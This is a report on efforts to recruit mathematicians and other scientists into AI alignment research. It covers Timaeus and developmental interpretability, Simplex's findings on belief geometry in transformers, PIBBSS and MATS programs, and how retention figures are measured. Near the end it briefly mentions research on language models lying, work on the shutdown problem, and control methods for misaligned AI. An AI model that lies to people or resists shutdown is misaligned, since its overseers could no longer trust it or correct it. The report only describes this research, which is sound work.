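In July 2023, the organisers published *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a research agenda that they said had grown out of the first meeting. Developmental interpretability is the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training. The name comes from developmental biology, where researchers study embryos to understand adult animals. The agenda depends on the idea that enough of a network's structure forms during phase transitions to make them good places to look for it.

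The organisers listed four ways this could fail. Phase transitions might account for only a small part of the important structure, or there might be too many to sort through. Each one might involve so much of the network that nobody could understand it. Or researchers might understand many transitions separately and still be unable to explain the finished network. A visiting mathematician can use this list to recognise which results would be a reason to stop.

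At that point the organisers had no other funding. They asked for enough to spend six months checking whether the agenda was viable, and donors on Manifund gave $142,000, a little less than PIBBSS would spend on three affiliates for the same period. The organisation they founded, Timaeus, launched in October 2023 and dates the start of its planning to June, the month of the first meeting. Four months after the launch, Timaeus reported that two of its first papers had been mostly or entirely finished before the launch, so the grant did not pay for all of its early research.

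By early 2025, researchers at Timaeus, working with the University of Melbourne and others, had measured the learning coefficient in small language models and found that the models develop in stages, some of which are hard to see in the error rate. For instance, a model first learns which word tends to follow another, and only later learns to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text.

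Another experiment was closer to the formula. The team trained networks on simple prediction problems and found that some first learned a general method, then replaced it with a solution specialised for the problems in their training data. The specialised solution was more accurate on those problems but more complex, so the theory could explain why it came second. Two of the early papers were accepted at AISTATS and ICLR, both established machine-learning conferences.

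The link between the ideal learner and real training is still the weakest part. In a review attached to *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Kosoy called the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment, but thought it lacked this link and an explanation of what is special about neural networks compared with other singular models. She also doubted that phase transitions should be central, because the theory might explain how networks generalise whether or not they learn in sudden steps.

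Guillaume Corlouer examined the missing link during PIBBSS's 2023 fellowship. Nora and Dusan report that he simulated training on models with only one or two adjustable numbers. The theory's predictions matched the simulations in some cases, but seemed to conflict with them when training got stuck in a region known in the theory as singular. Someone outside the founding group was testing the theory within months, which is a good sign even though the result was mixed.

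Funding became easier to find once there were papers. At one point Timaeus had six months of funding left and was asking for enough to last about a year. But it grew from four people in 2023 to eight, with around $2.5 million for 2025. Murfet left his university in early 2025 to direct Timaeus's research, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*. In 2026 he and other Timaeus leaders helped found Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs.

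A line of research has therefore gone from a few interested mathematicians to a well-funded organisation in about three years. Shallow Review estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time people work on learning dynamics and developmental interpretability, though not all of them use singular learning theory. This growth is strong evidence that interest turned into research, but much weaker evidence that the research has made AI safer. Timaeus said in 2025 that its experiments had not yet shown a benefit for safety. A year later, Resolution wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how deep learning works at the scale of the largest models. Several of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus, so this criticism included their own work.

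### Workshops with a shorter record

PIBBSS has run more than 15 workshops, retreats and other research events. The table describes four that it organised or helped organise, based on its appeal to donors and Nora and Dusan's review. Artificial life is the study of lifelike behaviour in simulations and machines, and the physics of information is the study of how physical systems store and process information.

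| Event | Format | Whom it brought together | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment workshop at the ALife conference, 2023 | Part of an existing conference, with a PIBBSS alumnus among its leaders | Artificial-life and alignment researchers | "A host of promising connections of people and ideas" |
| Agent Foundations for AI Alignment, October 2023 | Separate workshop | Agent foundations researchers, with several PIBBSS alumni among those invited | A sense that the field had broadened and deepened |
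| Physics of information and AI safety, March 2024 | Five days | Scholars from both subjects | None named |
| Computational mechanics and AI safety, June 2024 | Hackathon, online and in person | Open to people in both places | None named |

These results are too vague to check. Connections made at the ALife conference may have led to several papers or to none, and Nora and Dusan were writing soon afterwards. The format was promising because artificial life researchers could hear about the problem without travelling to an alignment event or reading an alignment forum, and an alumnus of the fellowship was well placed to explain it to them.

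PIBBSS has better evidence for a few individuals. Fernando Rosas, who studies complex systems, credits a PIBBSS retreat in March 2024 with changing his view of the field. The neuroscientist Adam Shai and others made computational mechanics a line of alignment research. But PIBBSS gave these examples to donors, and it would naturally mention scientists who joined the field before those who attended and didn't join.

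### What the productive meetings had in common

The singular learning theory meetings began with a particular method, so a mathematician could leave with a specific question to work on, such as whether the learning coefficient predicts anything about a real network. A general invitation to discuss what mathematics can do for alignment would have left her to find both the method and the problem.

The organisers also had the support of one academic, Murfet, before they invited the others. He could answer technical questions from other geometers and had students who could start work immediately. The interpretability paper gave everyone a common example. The meetings were close together, so participants could bring what they had tried since the last one. The first grant arrived before the founders had to find other jobs.

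These features are plausible causes of the success, but one success cannot show which of them mattered. Other organisers may have done the same things with a theory that did not apply to neural networks, and nobody would have written a history of it. The theory may also have been unusually suitable. Watanabe had neural networks in mind from the beginning, so mathematicians had less to translate than an ecologist or a lawyer would.

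Attendee surveys would help show whether these events lead to research only if organisers reported more than satisfaction. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, planned to expand its Alignment Workshops from two to three a year and hold them in new regions, including Asia, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Suppose 200 people attend one of these workshops, 60 answer a survey and 45 of those say they intend to start an alignment project. The organisers could report that 75% of respondents intend to start one, but those 45 people are only 22.5% of attendees, and some may have already planned to before they arrived.

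A year later, the organisers could ask all 200 attendees what they had done. A paper with someone they met at the workshop, a grant application or a new student working on the subject would be much stronger evidence than a stated intention. The same follow-up would suit ILIAD, a series of conferences on the mathematics of alignment, and the Simons Institute's workshops. It would take little effort, since the organisers already have everyone's email address.

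### Postdocs at the Fields Institute

A postdoc more directly addresses the shortage of time and money after a workshop. The Fields Institute, a mathematics research centre in Toronto, advertised two-year postdocs with PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS. PrincInt announced a salary of CAD 70,000 to 90,000 a year, or CAD 140,000 to 180,000 per person over the two years, before other costs. The posts last eight times as long as PIBBSS's summer fellowship, and their length is at the upper end of what Ryan Kidd recommended for people who connect theory with experiments.

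The posts are for research on the mathematical foundations of interpretability. Topics include the geometry of learning, which is close to Murfet's work, and renormalisation, a method physicists use to work out which small details of a system still matter at larger scales. Researchers could use renormalisation to look for a simpler description of a network with billions of parameters. The postdocs have mentors from PrincInt and two Toronto institutes, Schwartz Reisman and Vector, so they can get help with both the mathematics and its relevance to AI safety.

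A young mathematician can accept a post like this without leaving her discipline, because hiring committees know what a Fields Institute postdoc is. She can also publish a theorem about the geometry of learning in a mathematics journal. This makes it easier to return to a conventional mathematics career, but it could also tempt her towards elegant problems that have little to do with alignment. Applications closed on 31 January 2026, so it is too early for the posts to have produced much research. Resolution has asked for ideas for creating postdoc-like positions for younger researchers with their own agendas, and the Fields Institute posts could be an early test of such positions.

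## How do established researchers make the move?

A two-year postdoc suits a young mathematician who would be looking for a temporary post anyway, but it is a harder move for an established professor, who has a permanent post, lectures to give and doctoral students who depend on her. Organisers most want established professors because they can supervise others.

### Why a program for students fits a professor badly

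Suppose a professor of statistical physics gets a place in the PIBBSS fellowship. The stipend is well below a professor's salary in Britain or the United States. The program runs in the summer, so it conflicts with little of her teaching, but her students still need her in July. If she doesn't have tenure yet, she may also have one fewer paper to show her tenure committee.

A professor who joined a fellowship would be a beginner again, perhaps with a mentor who has published a tenth as much as she has. Ryan Kidd of MATS told PIBBSS's donors that MATS selects scholars to fit mentors' preferences, not for their original research ideas. This is reasonable for students, but it makes little use of a professor's experience in choosing research questions.

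An established researcher may be worse than a student at the practical work. PIBBSS considers lack of exposure to machine-learning engineering a common obstacle for senior theorists. A doctoral student can spend three months learning to train networks, while a professor may not have written much code since her students took over that work.

No arrangement solves all of these problems.

| Arrangement | What it makes easier | What stays difficult |
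|---|---|---|
| Paid leave | She works on alignment full-time and has a post to return to | Somebody has to cover her teaching, and her students see less of her |
| Visiting post | She works near specialists, and a sabbatical may cover her salary | Sabbaticals are infrequent, and her family may not want to move |
| Part-time affiliation | She keeps her post, her students and most of her salary | Alignment competes with everything else she has to do |
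| Short residency | She is away for only a few weeks | She has little time to learn engineering or finish a project |
| Leaving the university | She has all her time for alignment and can build a team | She gives up her job security and may find it hard to return |

### PIBBSS's affiliate program

PIBBSS introduced its affiliate posts in January 2024. They start with six months of support, but PIBBSS hoped that some affiliates would stay permanently. Supervision is light for a fellowship. Each affiliate usually has a call with a research adviser every two weeks, attends a retreat every quarter, and writes a quarterly report on progress and plans.

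PIBBSS initially looked for a strong prior understanding of AI risk and alignment, which a professor new to the field does not have. It later relaxed this, and in March 2026 PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* accepted a genuine commitment to learning about AI safety in place of earlier experience. The pay had risen from $5,000 a month to between $6,000 and $10,000. But PrincInt was not actively enrolling new affiliates, so outsiders could only send a general application.

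Working with an engineer may be the most useful part of the program for a theorist. PIBBSS also teaches theorists to maintain code that other people can run and extend, which it says significantly improved the quality and speed of experiments by one affiliate, the neuroscientist Adam Shai. Lucas Teixeira, PIBBSS's research director and a former research engineer, co-authored the resulting paper. A theorist who works with an engineer doesn't have to become a good programmer, but may be stuck if the engineer leaves.

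### Six weeks in January

PIBBSS and Iliad, the organiser of the ILIAD conferences, also tried a much shorter format. Their research residency in applied mathematics ran from 5 January to 13 February 2026 at the LISA office in London. It paid between $6,000 and $15,000 depending on seniority, or up to about $10,000 a month. Exceptional applicants were offered a remote option to make the residency compatible with an academic job.

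Residents worked with a mentor on one of more than 30 suggested topics, from neural network training to voting theory. They were supposed to finish with a detailed research proposal, not a paper. Iliad would then help them apply to funders such as Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI for a further 6 to 24 months of funding. A proposal is a sensible goal for six weeks, because professors already know how to write grant proposals and mostly need to learn which alignment questions are worth proposing.

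The dates were less sensible, since most universities teach in January and February. PIBBSS and Iliad mainly wanted doctoral students and postdocs, but said they would adjust the work and the pay for more experienced people.

Iliad then replaced the residency with a month-long taught course and a three-month mentored fellowship. These give a newcomer more time to learn the field and produce results, but Iliad announced both as entirely in-person in London. A summer cohort could still suit a professor. Iliad later announced cohorts of 11 and 14 weeks for October and November 2026, with a choice between London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Even with that choice, these cohorts would be hard to combine with teaching.

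### From neuroscience to Simplex

Adam Shai left academia. He has a PhD from Caltech and spent more than a decade studying how brains produce intelligent behaviour, most recently as a researcher at Stanford. According to MATS, he turned to neural networks because he thought AI safety was urgent. He became a PIBBSS affiliate and co-founded the research organisation Simplex with Paul Riechers.

Riechers brought much of the theory. He has a PhD in theoretical physics and had spent five years as a research fellow in Singapore, according to MATS. His research includes computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how predictable random or chaotic processes are. In Filan (2024), *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, the two founders discuss how they came to apply it to neural networks.

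The idea starts with the difference between producing a sequence and predicting it. Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin flip (0 or 1), and keeps repeating this cycle. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of one third. If she then sees a 0, the odds are two to one that it was the fixed 0, because the machine always prints 0 at the first position but only half the time at the coin flip. If the next digit is a 1, she knows where the machine is in the cycle and that a coin flip comes next.

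She now expects the next digit to be 0 or 1 with equal probability, just as she did before she saw anything. But her beliefs have changed, because she now knows that the two digits after the flip will be 0 and 1.

Computational mechanics gives the rule for these changes:

η′ = ηT / (ηT**1**)

Here η is the list of probabilities she gives to the machine's hidden states, and η′ is the new list. T is a table for the symbol she has just seen, giving the probability that the machine prints that symbol while moving from each state to each other state. The **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to one.

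### The predicted shape inside a transformer

If a process has three hidden states, every possible belief about its current state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For some processes, the beliefs that an ideal observer could reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. A researcher can calculate this shape before training any network.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such a shape in a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They trained it only to predict the next symbol in sequences of A, B and C generated by a process with three hidden states. The network's internal state at each symbol consisted of 64 numbers. The team used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection of those numbers that best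 matched the beliefs of an ideal observer, and the projected points formed the predicted fractal.

With 64 numbers to choose from, a regression might find a pattern that isn't there, so the team ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the network's design. The match held when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each was paired with the wrong sequence, the fractal disappeared and the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

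A second process tested whether the network kept information it did not need to predict the next digit. The process generated two random digits and then a third that depended on whether they matched. An observer of this process can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between these beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched the next-digit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network therefore represented more than the next digit, although the information was spread over several layers.

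This is strong evidence for a prediction that could easily have been wrong. But the team used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, while a language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000. They also showed only that the network contains the beliefs, not how it updates them. The hope for alignment is that researchers could eventually read what a large model believes about its situation, but experiments this small can't show whether they will.

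### What others have built on it

The work spread quickly, and PIBBSS told donors that it was the most upvoted research post of 2024 on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Upvotes measure interest rather than correctness, and the hackathon on computational mechanics that PIBBSS helped run in June 2024 produced more useful evidence. One participant found the same geometry in recurrent neural networks, an older design. Another built a transformer by hand that predicted the second process perfectly without storing beliefs in this simple form. Networks therefore don't have to store beliefs this way, which makes it more interesting that the trained ones did.

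A junior researcher whom Shai mentored through MATS studied how a transformer updates its beliefs. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), the researcher found a constrained form of belief updating in the network's attention, the mechanism that lets it use earlier symbols.

Simplex then took on the problem of scale. In a world with many parts, the number of possible combinations grows so fast that no network could track them all. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences from five hidden processes running at once, where beliefs about each process vary in two dimensions. A network would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions to track every combination, but only 5 × 2 = 10 to track each process separately.

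The network settled on about ten dimensions, although nothing in the data indicated that there were five processes. When the team made the processes depend on each other, so that tracking them separately lost information, the network still began by tracking them separately and added dimensions later. This makes it more plausible that a large model's beliefs have a structure people could read, although the data was artificial, with 433 symbols.

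The theory also does not predict how a network will treat sequences that were not in its training data, a limitation that *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes while using the same approach. More scale will not fill this gap, and alignment researchers care a great deal about such cases.

Simplex has become more secure. It was an Astera Institute grantee when Mahalingam (2025) interviewed its founders for *Understanding intelligence*, and by February 2026 it was part of the institute. The paper on factored representations has nine authors, seven of whom worked there. Shai and Riechers also mentor together at MATS.

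### Keeping a post, or taking leave from it

Fernando Rosas became a PIBBSS affiliate without giving up his academic career. He has published more than 125 papers on complex systems, and when he joined he was a lecturer at Sussex with research posts at Imperial College London and Oxford. He told PIBBSS that before a retreat changed his mind, he had seen only vague discussions of policy and engineers building bigger models, and had "no idea of how to start".

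Rosas could draw on his background in complexity science. Researchers in that field study how the parts of a system combine into a whole, which is close to the question of how a network divides the world into parts. He is an author of the 2026 paper on factored representations, and he still lists all three universities there. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends that work to agents that interact with each other. Its acknowledgements mention grants from UK AISI and Coefficient Giving to a researcher with the initials F.E.R., who is almost certainly Rosas. He seems to have made alignment a lasting part of his research, though probably not all of it.

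In June 2022, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, announced on his blog that he would take a year's leave to work on the theoretical foundations of AI safety at OpenAI. He stayed for two years and worked mostly from Austin, near his family and students, an arrangement that few visiting posts allow.

His best-known project there was a watermark for text written by a language model. At each step, the model gives every possible next word i a probability pᵢ. A secret key then assigns each word a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 that looks random, and the system picks the word with the highest value of:

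rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

Suppose two words are equally likely, and the key assigns them the numbers 0.9 and 0.4. The system compares 0.9² = 0.81 with 0.4² = 0.16 and picks the first word. Over many different passages, each word still appears half the time, so the writing is no worse. But the chosen words' numbers average about 0.67, whereas the numbers for words a person chose without the key would average 0.5. Anyone with the key can detect the difference in a long enough passage.

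OpenAI built a prototype of the watermark but had not released it in ChatGPT by the time Aaronson left. Someone can easily remove the watermark by having another model reword the text. Even a perfect watermark would only help catch people who misuse AI, such as students who cheat, and would not make a model do what its users intend.

When Aaronson announced his leave, he said he did not know what his field, complexity theory, could contribute to alignment. He later recalled that when he reported progress on watermarking, Ilya Sutskever would encourage him and then ask for a mathematical definition of what it means for an AI to love humanity, which Aaronson could not give. He has argued that a science needs either experiments or a precise mathematical theory to make progress, and in 2022 this part of alignment had little of either.

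He returned to his university in 2024 and kept working on the subject. In 2025 he and John Dunbar published a paper on a conjecture from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a circuit or network has a very surprising property, there is a short explanation of it that a computer can check. This problem suits a complexity theorist much better than defining love does. His leave may have helped alignment research more than it helped OpenAI, because he learned enough to recognise a good problem when somebody else stated it.

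Rosas and Aaronson both still work at universities, so a list of their employers would not show a career change. The main difference is that Rosas joined people who were already using mathematics close to his own, while Aaronson spent much of his leave looking for a question to work on.

### Where can a visitor go in 2026?

The largest new offer is the MATS Residency, which MATS announced in August 2026. It lasts 6 to 24 months and will take up to 30 people a year. One of its three tracks is for experienced researchers from adjacent fields, including established academics considering a sabbatical. Residents keep control of their own research. They can also start on different dates, which helps anyone who has to finish teaching a term. The longer stays match the one to two years Kidd had recommended.

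The Residency may not attract many researchers from outside computing and policy. MATS's examples of people it wants include machine-learning professors and policy researchers, so an ecologist might not see herself as a candidate. Applications for the first intake close on 31 October 2026 and residents start in early 2027, so nobody yet knows whether professors will come.

Shorter visits often depend on knowing someone. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a two-week visit to ARC at the invitation of Mike Winer, a physics postdoc. The visitor had been curious about ARC since it opened in 2021 but had considered its work unusually abstract. Two weeks is long enough to learn what such a group does day to day and hardly disrupts a career, but a scientist with no friends in the field may never be invited.

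### Are a few senior recruits worth many juniors?

The argument for recruiting senior researchers is that they bring others into the field. A professor can put several doctoral students on alignment, persuade colleagues to take it seriously, and start a line of research that employs others. PIBBSS says its approach relieves the shortage of mentors. Its best example is Shai, who was due to take on MATS scholars within about a year of the affiliate program's start.

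Kidd similarly thinks that people who connect theory with experiments can have an outsized influence on the field, and that the few who succeed become "household names" and usually build organisations. That is probably true, but a donor would also need to know how many established scientists tried alignment for a year and returned to their old subject without producing anything useful.

There have been few successes. Out of about 50 fellows and six affiliates, PIBBSS named four academics when describing its work with senior researchers: Rosas, Shai, the mathematician Yevgeny Liokumovich and the law professor Gabriel Weil. An outsider's theory led to a new organisation in two cases, Timaeus and Simplex, but these cases are not fully independent. PIBBSS credits Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel with bringing in both Daniel Murfet and Riechers, and he co-authored the first Simplex paper. Both theories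 were already about learning or prediction. The two cases may show that one person was good at spotting relevant mathematics, rather than that seniority matters.

PIBBSS also believes the greater seniority of its 2024 fellows led to more sophisticated and complete research. But PIBBSS changed other parts of the program that year too, so seniority may be only part of the reason.

Senior recruits can be worth the money without being dramatically better than junior ones. By PIBBSS's estimates, three affiliates for six months cost about as much as five fellows for three months. If even one of those affiliates goes on to supervise several people, funding the affiliates is probably the better use of the money, especially while employers have more promising junior researchers than they can supervise.

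Senior and junior recruits also depend on each other. A junior researcher found how the transformer updates its beliefs, with mentorship from Shai and funding from MATS. A professor who joins alignment without students, an engineer, or funding to hire either may produce no more than a good postdoc would, while costing more.

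## Who stays in alignment afterwards?

New recruits can relieve the shortage of mentors only if they keep working on alignment long enough to supervise others. But organisers rarely define what counts as staying. Staying could mean taking a job at an AI safety organisation, publishing alignment papers from a university post, teaching a course on AI safety, or helping a former mentor with an occasional paper.

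### How the definition changes the figure

Suppose an organiser traces all 20 former fellows of a program two years after it ended. Four work at safety organisations. Three have university posts and spend most of their research time on alignment. Two teach a course on AI safety but do research on something else, and five occasionally collaborate with their former mentors. The other six have no further connection with the subject. (These numbers are illustrative.)

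| What counts as staying | Fellows | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| A job at a safety organisation | 4 | 20% |
| Alignment as the main research subject, with any employer | 7 | 35% |
| The above, or teaching a course on AI safety | 9 | 45% |
| Any continuing contribution | 14 | 70% |

Counting only jobs at safety organisations makes sense for a program that trains staff for them, but it is a poor measure for a cross-disciplinary program because it treats every professor who keeps her post as a loss. Counting any contribution has the opposite problem, since someone who comments on one draft a year would raise the figure as much as someone who changed careers. The 35% figure is the best measure of how many people made a transition, though it leaves out occasional collaborators, who may be the ones carrying ideas between fields.

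Some people are hard to classify under any definition. In a 2024 MATS survey, one former participant was a postdoc who worked on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had gone back to a PhD at Imperial and was trying to build it around an idea from the program. An organiser who looked only at employers would put them in the same category, since both worked at universities. A third had interested other people at their university in alignment, and their adviser, who would not appear in any retention figure, was about to offer a course on AI safety.

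Publications can also mislead, because academic papers take a long time to appear. During PIBBSS's 2022 fellowship, Sandbrink and colleagues began a project on how well reinforcement learning can model human development, and they published it at a cognitive science conference in 2024. The paper shows that they finished the project, but they could have done so in their spare time while working on something else.

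### What PIBBSS has reported

After its first summer, PIBBSS estimated that the fellowship had a significant counterfactual effect on 12 of its 20 fellows. It explained the estimate partly by noting that many of these fellows had known little or nothing about alignment before. The estimate is not a retention rate, because a biologist who first learned about AI risk through the fellowship could count among the 12 and still go back to biology afterwards.

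It also reported that some fellows had changed their research or careers, taken jobs, or begun helping the field to grow, but gave no numbers for each. Before the program, PIBBSS had worried that people from such varied disciplines would be less likely to commit to alignment for the long term. It had seen no sign of this by the time of its review, but added that it was "largely too early to tell."

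Nora and Dusan were more confident in the 2023 review. They were pleasantly surprised by the fellows' lasting commitment and believed they had brought about more counterfactual transitions than in 2022. They said fellows had since published relevant work, taught university courses on AI safety, joined other programs such as Astra, worked for safety organisations such as Apart, or become PIBBSS affiliates. But they were still choosing the 2024 cohort when they wrote this, so the fellows had been out of the program for less than nine months. Fellows could start new jobs in that time, but it is too short to show that their commitment will last.

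By early 2025, PIBBSS had told donors that alumni had worked at UK AISI, Simplex and Apart, and on the safety teams of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it did not say how many had worked at each. One person at each of the five would be 10% of its roughly 50 fellows, while five at each would be half. PIBBSS also did not say how many alumni it had traced, how many had returned to their home fields, or how long after the program it had checked.

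Different programs can also claim the same success. PIBBSS and MATS both cite Simplex as an organisation that their alumni founded or co-founded. Both programs may have helped, but a donor who added up the organisations each program claims would count Simplex twice.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships and estimated that about 80% still worked in AI safety. He calls this estimate preliminary. He used AI tools to extract the data, and told a reader that he had no formal definition of working in AI safety and had been "eyeballing it a bit."

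The true share is probably lower. Clay's data included people still in a fellowship, who had not left yet. He could also find only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and an ecologist who has returned to ecology has less reason to mention it than someone applying for AI safety jobs. More than half the profiles came from MATS and GovAI, a program for AI governance researchers. Only 31 came from PIBBSS, and Clay did not publish a separate retention figure for them.

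A complete follow-up of one cohort would be much better evidence. PIBBSS has published the names and projects of all 18 fellows from 2023, so anyone could look them up. A fair rule would be to classify each fellow by their main research subject on a fixed date, based on their own professional page, or as unknown if the page is unclear.

Job titles alone would not show who stayed in alignment, especially among philosophers. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini was an assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark during his fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, according to the center's *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*. His title would be the same whether he kept writing about AI or returned to other parts of philosophy. The center's fellowship page lists the philosophers' papers and workshops but gives no retention figure.

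### Four careers after a fellowship

Gabriel Weil was an assistant professor of law when he joined PIBBSS in 2023, and in early 2025 he was still one, at Touro University. By then he had also joined PIBBSS's board and was working on questions that combine legal theory with AI safety. Nora and Dusan describe his case as a transition to AI alignment. He has continued to work on AI risk well after the fellowship, but an organiser who counted only jobs at safety organisations would record him as having left, and one with a strict definition of alignment might exclude him anyway because liability law belongs more to AI governance. But lawyers probably give a proposal about tort law more attention when it comes from a law school than from an AI safety nonprofit.

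Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto, added singular learning theory to his existing research topics during PIBBSS's 2024 fellowship. PIBBSS says he might not have moved into this research otherwise. It expected him to keep working with researchers in developmental interpretability and "potentially" to supervise PhD students in AI safety. In its appeal to donors, it had said more firmly that he planned to direct his own students towards such projects. Mathematicians often work on several subjects at once, so it would be unreasonable to expect him to drop geometric analysis. A student's thesis on learning theory would be better evidence that he stayed in alignment than any change to his job title.

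Agustín Martínez Suñé used the fellowship to find his next academic post. In 2024 he combined language models with automated planning, which searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, to give measurable guarantees about the safety of AI agents. PIBBSS reports that this work led directly to an informal postdoc offer from a leading university. He also began setting up an AI safety scholarship program for Argentina. A retention figure would include only him, although the scholarships could matter more than whether he stays if they attract even two or three good students.

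Robert Long, one of the philosophers at the Center for AI Safety, is now executive director of Eleos AI, a new nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing or deserve moral consideration. Around the time of the fellowship, he was doing similar work on AI sentience and language models' reports about themselves. A broad survey of AI safety would probably count him as having stayed, but a survey of alignment might not, because Eleos focuses mainly on what people owe to AI systems.

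Long's career also shows why staying in alignment is weak evidence that a program had an effect. According to the Center for AI Safety's page *Robert Long*, he had been a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute while still a PhD student. The institute worked on the risks of advanced AI, so he would probably have continued in this area without the later fellowship.

Elliott Thornley is easier to classify than these four. He was at MIT in 2026 and still working on the shutdown problem, which is alignment research by almost any definition. But he too had posted a draft on a related subject within weeks of the fellowship's planned start.

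### How MATS alumni compare

MATS is larger than PIBBSS and has published more about its alumni. In early to mid-2024 it surveyed people from its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (methods for keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS counted both groups, 78% of respondents, as still in the field.

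The response rate makes this figure less certain than it looks. It implies that MATS had about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they were still doing alignment research and about 85 did not reply. If none of those 85 had stayed, retention would be:

56 / 157 = 36%

If all of them had stayed, it would be:

(56 + 85) / 157 = 90%

Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field are less inclined to answer questions about it, so the true figure was probably below 78%. Independent research is also a less secure way to stay in the field than a job. If MATS had counted only people in jobs or internships, the lowest possible figure would have been 22%.

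MATS said when advertising its summer 2026 program that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. It had supported 446 fellows by then. MATS did not explain how it calculated the percentage, so the figure is not independent confirmation of the earlier survey.

A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents but no stated response rate, and its results are hard to interpret. According to a table in an analysis of MATS's alumni, about 95% of the 106 people it covers worked at AI safety organisations and about 81% at frontier AI companies, which would mean that at least three-quarters belong in both categories. The accompanying text puts the share at safety organisations lower, at 50% to 80% or more. Alumni who are doing well were also more likely to answer, according to the analysis. The 2024 survey is more useful because readers can see how many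 people are missing.

Even an accurate MATS figure would be a poor guide to what PIBBSS should expect. Of the respondents in 2024, 80% had no degree higher than a master's, while PIBBSS's typical fellow in 2023 was finishing a PhD or already a postdoc. After a summer on alignment, a recent graduate may get her best job offer from a safety organisation, but a professor of mathematics already has a good job, and probably a mortgage and doctoral students to supervise. Lower retention at PIBBSS would therefore not mean that it had done a worse job of interesting its fellows in alignment.

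MATS also selects people whose experience is already close to the research they would do. For the empirical track of its summer 2026 program, it multiplied an applicant's score for research skills by 0.6 if her experience was distant from the research she had applied to join. Research skills made up half the total, so an otherwise perfect applicant from a distant field would lose 20 points out of 100, and she could lose another 17.5 if she had no experience of machine-learning engineering. MATS introduced this process after the cohorts it surveyed in 2024, but it shows how different its aims are from those of PIBBSS. PIBBSS wants people like a neuroscientist or lawyer with an unusual idea, whom MATS would tend to reject under this scoring.

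### Why people stay or leave

Most of the evidence about why people stay comes from alumni's comments and requests. After its 2024 summer fellowship, PIBBSS listed more structured follow-up support among the needs raised in feedback. It planned to provide more in 2025 but did not describe what fellows wanted. MATS alumni had been more specific earlier in 2024, when 46% said they would benefit from introductions to research collaborators and 39% from job recommendations.

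Money is probably the most urgent problem for people without a post to return to. PIBBSS's summer fellowships end in September, and universities often hire many months before a job begins, so a fellow who wants an academic post may need to support herself for most of a year. MATS offers a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which about 75% of its participants take. PIBBSS had only six affiliates in early 2025, some of whom had never been fellows, compared with 12 fellows the previous summer.

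Guillaume Corlouer did make that step. After his 2023 fellowship, he joined PIBBSS's first group of affiliates, where he and Dombrowski studied lying in language models. A workshop at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the study in 2024. Six months of further support was evidently enough for them to begin and finish a new project. Without it, Corlouer might have had to spend much of that time applying for jobs.

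Short grants can keep someone in the field for a while but also wear them out. One MATS alum had spent years applying for AI safety positions compatible with their circumstances, and said that working on short-term grants had become too stressful. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome." These are only two people, but almost a third of respondents were working independently, so many others could have the same problem.

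A permanent job solves the money problem if one is available. In the 2024 survey, 54% of respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. When alumni explained in 2025 how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. A reference from an alignment researcher helps with applications to safety organisations but may carry little weight in a biology department, so newcomers who want to stay in academia get less from this kind of help.

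Clay found that 11% of the people in his data had gone on to another fellowship, including three of the 31 from PIBBSS. This seemed inefficient to him, but a reader replied that some people may need six months to change careers where others need three. That seems right for someone learning a new subject. But it means that a follow-up soon after a program may count people as having stayed in alignment when they are still looking for a job.

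Collaborators matter most to people who go home to a department where nobody else works on alignment. One PIBBSS mentor in 2023 said their own university had plenty of smart people but almost none who did alignment research. A visiting fellow who returns to a law school or an ecology department will usually be even more isolated. After its first summer, PIBBSS reported three to five long-term collaborations between fellows and mentors, a reasonable number for 20 fellows. In 2023, one fellow counted about ten actual or potential collaborators gained through the program and around 30 new people they would feel comfortable asking about research. Contacts like these are easy to maintain, and they let someone continue in alignment without moving to London or Berkeley.

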